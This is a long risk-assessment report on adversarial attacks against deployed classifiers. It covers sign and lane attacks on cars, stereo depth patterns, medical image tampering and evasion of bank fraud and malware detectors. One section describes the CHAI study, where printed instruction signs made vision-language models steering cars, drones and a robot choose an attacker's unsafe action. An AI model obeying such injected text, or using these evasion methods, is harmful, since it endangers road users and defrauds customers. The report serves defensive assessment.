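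Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one car doing both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three published attack methods and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. The car displayed the sign every time in 28 combinations and never in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced them had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer.

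In these tests, an attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign. No car ran a stop sign, and the results don't show what any of them would have done at a real junction. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed that signs made without access to the model consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Both results can be true, because an attack can work reliably on one car and fail on another. An attack that works on only some cars may be enough for someone who wants to cause a crash at a particular junction, especially if those cars are common.

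The success rate may be low partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues placed an ordinary sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car has five independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works half the time on each, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

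Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that the stickers fooled kept stop signs in memory for a full minute. The other car that could recognize stop signs dropped them from memory within 20 seconds, yet every attack on it failed.

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With the same five chances, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In tests on research models, Wang and colleagues allowed for memory and found that one method for creating phantom signs succeeded 87.6% of the time with access to the model and 64.2% by transfer. Their method for hiding signs succeeded only 45.1% and 12.4% of the time. A phantom stop sign on a fast road could make a car brake suddenly in front of a lorry. An assessor who considers only missed signs will overlook this danger, even though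 phantom signs were easier to produce in these tests.

### When a late detection is as bad as none

Wang and colleagues also recalculated the white-box success rates of the three hiding attacks on research models. Averaged over all distances, the rates were 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%. Allowing for memory reduced them to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may not be appropriate to call such attacks effective against a whole system, even when the attacker has the model.

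That conclusion holds for a car that only displays signs to its driver, but it is too reassuring for a car that has to brake. The calculation counts the attack as a failure if the car reads the sign at any point before passing it, yet a car travelling at 30 mph that first reads a stop sign from five metres away will not stop in time. The results for RP₂, a sticker attack from 2018, show how much this timing matters.

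| Distance to the sign | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m | 10–15 m | 5–10 m | 0–5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at hiding it | 100% | 99.9% | 65.4% | 23.8% | 10.0% | 41.8% |

If the car has one independent chance to register the sign in each five-metre stretch, multiplying all six figures gives a probability of only 0.65% that the sign stays hidden the whole way. But the probability that it stays hidden until the car is 15 metres away is 65%. The car in the worked example needs 13 metres for an emergency stop, so it would then have two metres, or about 0.15 seconds, to start braking. An assessor should ask for success rates by distance and multiply only those for distances at which reading the sign would still help.

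The low speed of the product tests may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, about six times as long as at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign.

In these recalculated results, one of the hiding attacks had a higher success rate with access to the model, but the other two did slightly better by transfer, at 14.5% and 11.0%. The comparison isn't fair, because the transferred attacks were tested on six different models and the white-box attacks on the ones their designers had originally chosen. An assessor therefore can't measure the value of model access directly from these figures.

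### The car that steered into the oncoming lane

Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial changes to images have "caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into lanes going in the opposite direction". The lane-detection study among their references, *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), reports experiments on a Tesla Model S in auto-steer mode. It found that very unobtrusive markings could make the car detect a lane that wasn't there and follow it. This was a product test, though the quoted sentence could easily be mistaken for a report of road accidents.

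Several researchers who worked on the paper were at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, whose own report on Tesla's Autopilot attracted wide press coverage. Business Insider reported that the lab placed three small stickers on the road, and that Tesla said no customer had ever experienced the problem in real driving. GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* describes a demonstration on a closed road and notes that a driver could have prevented a collision by taking the wheel or braking.

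Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 mph, close the gap between them at 45 metres per second. If one crosses into the other's lane when they are 100 metres apart, both drivers have about two seconds to brake or steer, and the second driver can't know that the first car's classifier has made an error.

The Keen researchers had far more access than a passer-by would. According to the abstract of their report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, they had root privileges, or full control, on the Autopilot computer and used an optimisation algorithm to generate adversarial examples. But only the person who designs a working pattern needs that access, so the number of people able to carry out the attack could grow quickly once somebody publishes a pattern that others can put on a road.

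*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes patches that imitate ordinary dirt on the road and mislead the system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. In tests that relied on simulation, it reports a 100% collision rate in several scenarios, including with automatic emergency braking switched on. Emergency braking reacts to obstacles ahead, so a car that drifts sideways towards one may detect it too late. An assessor should therefore check that each safeguard works against the specific error, not just that the car has it.

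### Misjudged distances

Attackers can also target a vehicle's sense of distance. Some vehicles and robots use a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how many pixels it has shifted from one to the other. This shift, the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

distance = f × B / disparity

Here f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels and B is the distance between them. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that repeated patterns confuse the matching step because a point on one stripe looks much like the same point on the next. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, B is 0.3 metres, and a striped wall is 10 metres away. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels will match almost as well, and these put the wall at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

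A car that underestimates its distance to an obstacle may brake for no reason and endanger the people in the vehicle behind. It may brake too late if it overestimates the distance, which endangers its own occupants and whoever is in front.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this weakness on a real vehicle by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The following vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger a response such as braking. In simulations and tests with a vehicle at a controlled site, the team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The attack needs little or no knowledge of a particular model because the ambiguity comes from stereo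 matching itself. Rampazzi also warns that the failure can happen without an attacker, and that a striped fence may be enough to cause it. If ordinary scenery can cause the failure, the owner has a reason to fix it however unlikely an attack is.

The university's announcement gives no success rates. Other work suggests that the pattern has to be chosen carefully. *DepthVanish* found that simple repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect: the system estimated that a patch 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. Rampazzi's team says that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it strategically. The disagreement may come from differences in the patterns or the systems, and an owner can find out which result applies to their own vehicle by testing patterns of different sizes and spacings.

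Two other research teams have tested stereo attacks physically. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes driving an unmanned ground vehicle towards two printed patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres. One patch was made by optimising individual pixels and the other by combining simple features such as repeated blocks. The second method matters to an assessor because it doesn't need pixel-by-pixel gradients. The attack in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object in a printed texture that blends it into the background. When the researchers ran the attack through a full set of driving perception software, the vehicle missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. This is better evidence of harm than a wrong distance alone, although a faulty path may not lead to a collision.

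### Signs that give a robot orders

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. The model uses images of the scene to select an action such as "stop" or "proceed", so for this purpose it works as a classifier. It can also read text in the scene, which gives an attacker another way to influence the action.

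In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with written instructions in the scene and searched for the wording and colours most likely to make the model follow them. The attacker must be able to query the model and must know the instructions its developers gave it, but doesn't need its weights. One target was DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about six camera images before choosing an action. When DriveLM used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to design the signs. The researchers inserted the signs digitally, so this figure comes from a simulation.

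They then printed signs for a small robot car in a laboratory. A second robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was "stop", but the attacker wanted "proceed". The team photographed the scene from the car's position in different conditions and recorded the model's commands. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action, first without a sign and then with one. The results for the two digital tests come from images the team had not used to design the signs. InternVL's weights are public.

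| Test | GPT-4o: no sign → sign | InternVL: no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, digital signs | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone choosing a landing site, digital signs | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

Without a sign, InternVL still chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving images, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The system would be dangerous on a road even if nobody attacked it. GPT-4o was much more reliable without a sign but much easier to mislead with one, perhaps because it reads text better, as Burbano and colleagues suggest. Both models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

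GPT-4o's explanations are useful for judging safeguards. In the robot test, it identified that the vehicle might collide with something, but then interpreted the sign as suggesting that moving forward was safe. A developer might have counted the model's ability to reason about collisions as a safeguard, but the sign led that reasoning to the wrong conclusion. The sign would have no effect on a separate distance sensor that cuts the motor before contact, because the sensor doesn't process text.

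The possible harm depends on the robot. A small laboratory car that bumps into another does little damage. In the drone scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker uses a sign to direct it to the crowded one. The people on that roof might have only seconds to move, and nobody on board can take over.

### How far the evidence on vehicles reaches

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys a much wider range of attacks. Researchers have used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, making the classifier read it as 80 km/h. Others have made patches that stay dull by day but light up in headlights at night, or have flashed LEDs to add stripes that only the camera records. Other attacks use patterns that hide pedestrians from infrared detectors, or road posters that make a car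 detect an obstacle that isn't there.

Some of these attacks use gradients from the target model, some use a surrogate model, and the mirror attack needs only a mirror and sunlight. Gupta and Passerone judge that evasion can require only low to medium capability, such as a line of sight to the vehicle, and that attackers can repeat it elsewhere with cheap materials. They consider attacks on the model itself harder to start but reusable, because a model extracted from one car may help attackers target many others. In a large fleet, this can expose many more people than those in a single car.

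A second sensor is a common safeguard, but the survey shows that it isn't always independent of the first. In one attack, researchers spoofed a vehicle's laser scanner with signals consistent with what its camera saw, so that the two sensors appeared to agree. They tested this against five models that combine camera and laser data. A defence can also reduce the time left to react. Gupta and Passerone note that hardening a model may slow it down, and at 30 mph a vehicle travels 1.3 metres in every extra tenth of a second.

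The survey mentions two well-known crashes, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian. It presents both as examples of poor robustness, not as attacks. The crashes show that errors in automated driving can lead to serious harm when the safeguards fail, but not how often anyone would cause such an error on purpose. An assessor can therefore use them as evidence for the later steps in the chain but not for the first.

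### Medical images

Hospitals often have more time than drivers to catch a mistake. Suppose a classifier sorts chest scans so that a radiologist reads the suspicious ones the same day and the rest three weeks later. An attacker alters a scan so that the classifier calls it normal. The scan goes to the back of the queue, and the safeguard is the radiologist who eventually reads it. The delay may do little harm to a patient with a slow-growing tumour, but it could kill a patient with a collapsed lung. If the hospital lets the classifier close cases without a human reader, nobody may look at the scan until the patient gets worse.

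A human reader is a good safeguard against faint changes that only affect the classifier, but a weaker one if the attacker changes the anatomy shown in the image. In a laboratory test, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used software to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. They showed the altered images to a classifier and to radiologists, who recognised some as fakes but missed others. Anyone who counts on a radiologist to catch an attack should therefore test the radiologist with altered images too.

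Raff and colleagues object that altering the medical record is easier than attacking the classifier. Their objection is convincing when the attacker is an intruder who wants to hurt a patient. Someone who has broken into a hospital's systems and can replace a scan may also be able to change the diagnosis or a drug dose, which requires no machine learning. In that case the hospital should protect its records first, which will also protect the images.

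The objection fails when the person who submits the image gains from the error. Suppose an eye clinic earns a fee for each operation, and an insurer approves operations only if its classifier finds disease in a photograph of the eye. The clinic takes the photographs, so it can alter them without breaking into any system. It can't edit the insurer's decision, and a false note in its own records won't change the classifier's output. Altering the photograph is then the direct way to get the fee, and the injury is an operation the patient didn't need. Finlayson and colleagues (2019) argued early on that health care payments create such motives, and supported the argument with laboratory attacks on classifiers for images of the eye, chest and skin.

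The clinic would still need the insurer's model or a good surrogate. It would also need a dishonest or careless surgeon, because an honest one who examined the patient's eye would find it healthy. For each classifier, an assessor can list everyone who supplies images and ask what each would gain from a wrong output in either direction.

### Industrial plants

Factories and utilities use anomaly detectors as a safeguard, to classify sensor readings as normal or abnormal. An intruder causes damage by tampering with a pump or a valve, and also alters the sensor readings so that the detector wrongly classifies them as normal, which hides the tampering. Erba and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of concealment using data from water systems. Their laboratory work shows how a detector can fail, but it does not document attacks on working plants.

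Suppose an intruder switches on a pump that fills a chemical tank. The liquid is one metre below the rim and rises by half a metre an hour, so the tank will overflow in two hours. If the detector raises an alarm at once, the operators have nearly all of that time to respond. If it raises no alarm, the next chance to notice is a worker's inspection, which happens every four hours. The tank will then overflow before the inspection about half the time, endangering workers nearby. A float switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is full would prevent the accident, as long as the intruder can't disable it over the network.

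An intruder with this much control may have an easier option, such as turning off the alarm. That works if the detector runs on computers the intruder already controls. It works less well if the detector runs on a separate machine, where the intruder can change the incoming readings but not the software. A copy of the detector would then be valuable, because the intruder could test false readings on it in private before sending any. An assessor should therefore find out where the detector runs and whether at least one safeguard uses measurements that an intruder on the network can't change.

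### Military targets

Reports describe car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. One explanation is that the tyres confuse missiles that match camera images against stored pictures of their targets. The tyres are real, but their purpose is inferred, and the reports don't establish that any missile missed because of them. If the explanation is right, this is an evasion attack that needed no access to the model, only a guess about how it recognises aircraft.

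The side that hides its aircraft is defending itself, so a successful attack on the missile's classifier may at first reduce the number of people hurt at the airfield. The harm depends on what the missile does when it finds no match. It may land harmlessly if it aborts, but it could hit a building full of people if it looks for the next best match. For a weapon, the assessor should therefore trace what could happen after the classifier finds no target, as well as after it picks the wrong one.

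The more dangerous attack makes a civilian object look like a military one. An attacker might do this to draw fire away from a real target or to discredit the side that fires. Access to the model would help, as it does in forging a NeuralHash match, and an enemy could get that access from an unexploded weapon. A human operator who confirms each target can prevent this error only with a clear image, enough time to study it, and a working link to the weapon. A missile that chooses its target in the last few seconds of flight may leave the operator with none of these.

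## From a wrong classification to financial loss or a security breach

An attacker can profit directly from a wrong output when the classifier protects money or data. A thief who finds a way past a fraud detector can use it again remotely the next day on other accounts. The thief also chooses which errors to cause, so they tend to be expensive for the bank.

Some of these losses, unlike an injury, can be reversed. A bank that notices a wrong payment quickly may get the money back. An assessor therefore also has to ask how often the attacker can repeat the error, how soon someone will notice it, and how much the victim can recover.

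### What an induced error costs

Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that an automated system approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money voluntarily, or a court may order repayment, at some expense to the lender. A criminal who caused the approval may already have laundered the money or moved it to a country that won't cooperate. They conclude that an error caused by an attacker may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one.

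A simple formula shows where the difference comes from:

loss = n × A × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of wrong approvals, A is the average amount, and r is the share that the lender recovers. If a lender wrongly approves 20 ordinary applicants for £10,000 each and recovers 60% of the money, it loses £80,000. A criminal with 20 false identities would use each one to ask for the largest loan on offer, say £50,000. The lender would recover nothing and lose £1 million from the same number of errors. A lender that values every error at its usual £4,000 will badly underestimate the harm from an attack, and may then misjudge whether a more robust model is worth the price.

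The lender can limit each part of the formula by capping loans to new customers, holding the money for a few days, and checking for groups of similar applications.

Loan applicants also can't change everything the classifier considers. They can ask for a different amount or lie about their income, but they can't easily change a repayment record held by a credit agency. An applicant with a copy of the model could find out which unverified answers affect the score most. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, cites work that tests credit-scoring systems by searching for adversarial examples under constraints of this kind. A lender can start with a simpler check by listing the features that nobody verifies and measuring how far changes to them can move a rejected applicant's score.

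### Stealing from bank accounts

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much money such attacks could take. The researchers used about a million real transactions from a large banking group, from 2012 to 2015. The data contained no fraud, so they added artificial frauds based on schemes that criminals use against online customers. They trained six detectors on four months of the newer data and simulated attacks in the fifth month. The detectors ranked payments by how suspicious they looked and flagged the top 1%, about as many as a bank's staff can inspect.

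The simulated thief can make payments in a customer's name, for example by infecting the customer's phone, but controls little more than the amount and timing. The detectors use features such as the number of payments in the past day and the total for the past month, so a single payment changes many features. Following a gradient might lead to a combination of feature values that no payment could produce, such as a monthly total smaller than the daily total. The thief therefore generates possible payments, runs each one through a surrogate detector, and sends only those that the surrogate accepts.

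In the hardest case for the thief, the thief had a surrogate trained on the older data and one month of the victim's payment history, but no knowledge of the bank's detector. Carminati and colleagues call this a black-box attack, though the thief relies on transfer and never queries the detector. The table compares two plans, each for 1,600 payments in total. "Evaded" is the share of sent payments that the detector passed, and "noticed" is the share of victims for whom the detector detected the attack.

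| Detector | 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims: evaded / noticed / stolen | 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320 victims: evaded / noticed / stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 63% / 93% / €0.7m | 62% / 68% / €8.1m |
| Neural network | 85% / 44% / €1.6m | 88% / 22% / €14.0m |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 80% / 69% / €1.3m | 87% / 26% / €13.4m |
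| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 100% / 0% / €2.3m | 98% / 5% / €16.2m |
| Active learning (a model that learns from analysts' reviews) | 54% / 100% / €0.3m | 84% / 36% / €11.8m |
| Banksealer (a system in use at a bank) | 95% / 6% / €2.1m | 75% / 26% / €11.7m |

The thief aimed to steal €4 million under the first plan and €24 million under the second, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But against the random forest, the thief also took a larger share of the target under the second plan, 34% compared with 16% under the first.

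Every payment gives the bank another chance to notice the thief. Under the first plan, the surrogate let through about 12 payments per victim. If each payment independently had a 63% chance of passing the random forest, all 12 would pass 0.4% of the time (0.63¹²). In the simulation, however, attacks on 7% of victims went unnoticed, which suggests that payments from the same account tend to pass or fail together. With only three or four payments per victim, 32% went unnoticed. A detector that catches only about a third of fraudulent payments can therefore identify most of the affected accounts, if the bank reacts to the first alarm.

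Partial knowledge of the detector helped little. For example, knowing how the bank calculated its features did not make attacks on the random forest reliably more successful. Full knowledge helped much more, because a white-box thief could use an exact copy of the detector as the surrogate and discard every payment that would have raised an alarm. All the payments the thief sent evaded detection, on all six detectors. The worst loss was about €23 million, from logistic regression under the second plan, compared with €16.2 million without access to the model.

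The thief calculated no gradients and used the copy only to rehearse in private, like the intruder with a copy of a plant's anomaly detector. A bank therefore can't assume that its model is useless to criminals just because gradient methods are poorly suited to payments. Carminati and colleagues give a bank intern as their example of a white-box attacker, and an intern is a more likely source of the model than a customer.

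The sums are probably too high for ordinary accounts. Few private customers keep €75,000 available for transfer, and many would notice the loss even if the detector missed it. The data are also more than ten years old, so the comparison between levels of access is more useful than the totals.

### Evading fraud detectors without a copy

Fraudsters can also learn from a bank's refusals. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk, examined 2,880 labelled payment histories and found a cluster of 374 in which evasion was the main pattern. After a failed payment in this cluster, the next attempt was at the same merchant 95.6% of the time, and the median gap was 4.8 minutes. In a comparison group outside the cluster, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours.

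In one history from the cluster, the attempt after the first rejection used a new card on the same device and internet address. After the second rejection, the card and the device both changed but the address stayed the same. This is evasion by trial and error. A bank can respond by linking attempts through whatever has not changed, but it has only minutes to do so.

*TRIDENT-Seq* also describes a slower method called account warming, in which a fraudster builds up routine-looking activity before misusing the account. For example, a detector might compare each payment with the account's average. A €3,000 payment is 60 times the average on an account whose payments are usually about €50, but only six times the average after a few weeks of €500 payments between accounts that the fraudster controls. The fraudster can do this without knowing the detector's weights.

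In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) automated the trial-and-error approach to credit card fraud with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating what has already worked. Lunghi and colleagues report that the attack was effective on three datasets and against two detection systems, and that it needed much less knowledge than earlier attacks. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) also covers card fraud, using attacks that transfer between models.

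*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) reports that few studies examine attacks on fraud detectors and that confidentiality prevents researchers from sharing results. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that a bank is safe, since other banks have reasons not to publish theirs. The bank's own records of rejected payments and quick retries are better evidence of whether it is being attacked.

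### From one missed file to a breached network

A single harmful file that a malware detector misses can lead to damage across a whole company. Suppose an employee opens an infected attachment. The malware runs with the employee's permissions and collects passwords saved on the computer. The intruder uses them to log in to other machines until one of those machines reveals an administrator's password. The intruder can then copy customer records, delete the backups, and encrypt every computer for ransom. The detector plays no part in these later steps because the intruder is logging in with real passwords.

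Other layers of detection may still stop the attack. With invented figures, suppose that a file scanner misses 5% of ordinary malware, a program that monitors behaviour misses 30% of what gets past the scanner, and a network detector misses half of the rest. The chance of getting past all three is

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75%

If an attacker alters the file so that the scanner misses it 90% of the time, the chance rises 18-fold to 13.5%, but the company still catches most of these attacks. Behaviour monitoring is a useful second layer because the malware eventually has to do something harmful, however harmless the file looks. The multiplication is only valid if the layers fail independently, which is doubtful if two of them use the same vendor's model. As with Proofpoint's filter, a customer can ask for a test of all the layers together.

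Biggio and colleagues concluded from their gradient attacks that detectors for malicious PDF files "can be easily evaded". Raff and colleagues argue that criminals have an easier method, called packing. Cheap tools compress or scramble the contents of a malicious file, which unpacks itself when it runs. A detector can treat packing as suspicious or examine the program after it unpacks, so Raff and colleagues go too far when they say that packing evades all modern antivirus systems. But they are right that an attacker has no reason to calculate gradients if a standard packing tool already gets past a company's scanner.

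Criminals may also be able to automate the search. In 2025 Kyle Avery, of the security company Outflank, described training a language model to produce malware that sometimes evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial product. He used the product's alerts as feedback and did not need its weights, so the access required was closer to a customer's than to an insider's.

Intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic, raise the same problem later in a breach. An intruder with a copy of the detector can find out how much data can leave the network each day without raising an alarm. Stealing ten gigabytes while staying under a half-gigabyte limit would take 20 days, and a password change or a routine check in that time could end the theft.

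### Fraud with stolen faces

In the clearest real case of a large loss in this area, attackers defrauded a Chinese government tax system without using gradients. The system used face recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices for payment. According to Raff and colleagues, the attackers stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes, or computer-generated video, to make the faces respond as a live person would. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million.

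The attackers showed the classifier the face it was meant to match, so in a sense it recognised the face correctly. The mistake was to treat a matching face as proof that its owner was present. The attackers did not need a pattern that would make the classifier mistake one face for another, so adversarial training against small changes in pixels would probably not have helped.

Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints instead, or preferably registration in person and a cryptographic key that the user needs to sign each invoice. The key is the stronger remedy because a fingerprint reader is another classifier and people leave fingerprints on things they touch, whereas nobody can work out a secret key from a photograph. The tax office could also have limited the loss by holding large payments until someone confirmed them through another channel.

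### A patterned Toyota at DEF CON

Some people instead want a camera not to recognise them. On 7 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, the researcher Bill Swearingen demonstrated a pattern from his noRecognition project. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera, which reads number plates and records details such as a car's make and colour. The camera filmed the Yaris but apparently failed to classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*.

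Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* explains that if the software doesn't detect a car, it makes no database entry that the police could search or link to a route. A getaway car could then pass many cameras and leave only video that somebody would have to watch. But Swearingen's stated purpose is to protect privacy, and Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) describes his aim as letting people appear on video while making it harder for software to identify or track them. Many people who use such patterns may therefore have no criminal aim.

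Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports, citing the project's website, that Swearingen had full access to the weights of the models in his digital tests. The website lists 31.7 million tests on eleven targets, with software simulating the printing and photography. In the best result against a detector taken from a real camera, the detector missed in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The best result against YOLOv5, a popular public detector, was 90%. No single pattern worked against all eleven targets.

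Accounts of the eleven models differ. Assodigitale lists Flock's plate readers among the targets. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary and a weak source, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. One of the person detectors came from a commercial camera's firmware (its built-in software), and most of the other models are public ones such as YOLO and RetinaFace. Neither account identifies that camera as a Flock.

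It is therefore unclear whether Swearingen had the model that missed the Toyota. If he did, the demonstration was a white-box attack. Otherwise, the pattern transferred to a model he had never seen, and keeping a model secret would protect its owner less. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me" but that he was still looking for a pattern that worked across many.

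The demonstration is weak evidence of how well the pattern works. It was one test on one camera, and Centrum.cz notes that no independent audit, raw logs or complete video had been published. A camera that misses 5% of ordinary cars would produce the same result in one drive out of twenty, even without the pattern. A better test would send the same car past the camera many times, with and without the pattern, at different speeds and in different light. According to Bitdefender, Swearingen told reporters that the wheels were a challenge, which suggests that the side view may matter.

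He also has a commercial interest, since the project sells patterned clothing. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such products are mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust them without serious testing. That is good advice for buyers, but a camera's owner faces a different risk. A pattern that works only half the time may be useless to someone who must stay hidden, but it can still remove half of that person's journeys from the records.

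People can also see the pattern. Raff and colleagues make this objection to a printed patch that researchers put on a hat to defeat face recognition, because people nearby can see that the wearer has something to hide. The same is true of the Yaris. But Carscoops also describes a clear sticker for number plates, shown by the journalist Benn Jordan, that disrupts the software but leaves the plate readable to people, so a police officer might not notice it.

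### Losses beyond the first victim

An attack may cost more than the direct loss. A bank that fails to stop a thief from emptying an account may have to repay the customer, and may then blame the company that supplied the detector. Raff and colleagues say that current laws offer some possible recourse but no clear answers about liability for these attacks. The first thing to check is the supplier's contract, which may limit compensation to the price of the software. An attacker might also make a loan classifier appear to discriminate, and the lender would then have to explain decisions it never intended.

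A bank's response to an attack can also harm honest customers. The bank may lower the threshold at which it flags payments, and some of the extra payments it flags will be legitimate. False alarms were already common in Carminati and colleagues' validation data. About 290 of every 1,000 payments that the random forest flagged were legitimate. For Banksealer, which still had the bank's own settings and mainly treated payments from abroad as suspicious, the figure was about 915.

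Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month and raises the share it flags from 1% to 2%. Its staff then have 1,000 more payments to check each month. Even if 200 of those are fraudulent, 800 customers will have a legitimate payment delayed or refused. If one in twenty of them changes bank, the bank loses 40 customers a month. A thief with an up-to-date copy of the detector can choose payments that pass the new threshold, so the stricter threshold may harm customers without much benefit.

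When many organisations buy the same classifier, one attack can affect all of them at once. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports Flock's claim that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. A pattern that reliably hid cars from Flock's software could work against any agency running the same version. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against paying for robust models, but they make an exception for suppliers whose successful models other companies build into their systems.

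Suppose 100 firms each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, two firms suffer one in an average year, and more than ten almost never do. If all 100 use the same model and a single attack defeats it everywhere, the average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that no firm is breached and a 2% chance that all of them are. Insurers and repair teams that could easily help two firms might be overwhelmed by a hundred. The firms' suppliers and banks could also fail on the same day.

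When firms share a model, an attack may also become more likely. If an attack costs £200,000 to develop and brings in £20,000 per victim, it loses money against one firm, breaks even against ten, and makes a profit of £1.8 million against 100.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. This was an accident, not an attack on a classifier, but it showed how quickly a failure can spread among organisations that run the same software. A shared vendor can also send a repair to every customer at once, and may notice an attack on one customer in time to protect the others. A buyer can ask how long the vendor usually takes to detect an attack and send a repair, and can keep at least one safeguard that does not depend on that vendor.

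## Estimating how likely an attack is

There is almost no record of white-box attacks on classifiers, so an assessor can't estimate their likelihood by counting past cases, as an insurer does with burglaries. The assessor has to start with the people who might attack, asking who would want the classifier to be wrong, what they would gain, and whether defeating the model is their easiest way to get it.

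### The attacker's cheapest route

Attackers usually target a classifier to get something else, such as money. A thief will usually take the route that offers the most money for the least work and the smallest risk of arrest. For each possible attacker, the assessor can ask what the attacker wants and how attacking the classifier compares with other ways of getting it in gain, work and risk of arrest.

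1. Who are they, and what do they want?
2. Which routes to it are open to them, including those that involve no machine learning?
3. What would each route cost them in money, time and risk?
4. Does the cheapest route still depend on getting something past the classifier?

The last question matters because an easier route doesn't always avoid the classifier. A fraudster may find it easier to phone a bank's customers and persuade them to send money than to break into their accounts, but the bank's fraud detector still checks those payments.

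| Attacker and aim | A cheaper route | Does it still have to get past the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal who wants a crash at a junction | Remove the stop sign or put a bag over it | No, because the car correctly detects no sign |
| Intruder who wants to hurt a patient | Change the diagnosis or the dose in the records | No |
| Clinic that wants fees for unnecessary operations | Submit a photograph of another patient's diseased eye | Yes, but the photograph needs no alteration |
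| Fraudster who wants customers' money | Persuade customers by telephone to send it | Yes, because the bank still checks each payment |
| Criminal who wants malware on a company's computers | Hide the file with a standard packing tool | Yes, but the tool requires no knowledge of the model |

The cheapest route also depends on how often the attacker can use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal earns £500 from each computer infected. A packing tool costs £100 and gets a file past the scanner 20% of the time. Calculating an attack on the scanner's model takes £20,000 of work, but the resulting files get past it 90% of the time. After n attempts the expected profits are

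packing: 0.2 × £500 × n − £100

calculated attack: 0.9 × £500 × n − £20,000

The calculated attack becomes more profitable than the packing tool after 57 attempts, so a criminal with one target will use the packing tool. A gang with thousands of targets has a reason to attack the model instead, if the attack keeps working long enough.

### The case for a likelihood near zero

Raff and colleagues give the fullest argument that white-box attacks are unlikely. They rate three types of attack at three levels of access, as shown below. In an inversion attack, the attacker extracts information about a model or its training data.

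| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Near zero: "Unrealistic" | Near zero: "Unrealistic" | Near zero: "Impractical" |
| Inversion and model stealing | Low: "Solvable" | Low: "Solvable" | Near zero: "Impractical" |
| Evasion | Low: "Realistic" | Medium: "Realistic" | Near zero: "Impractical" |

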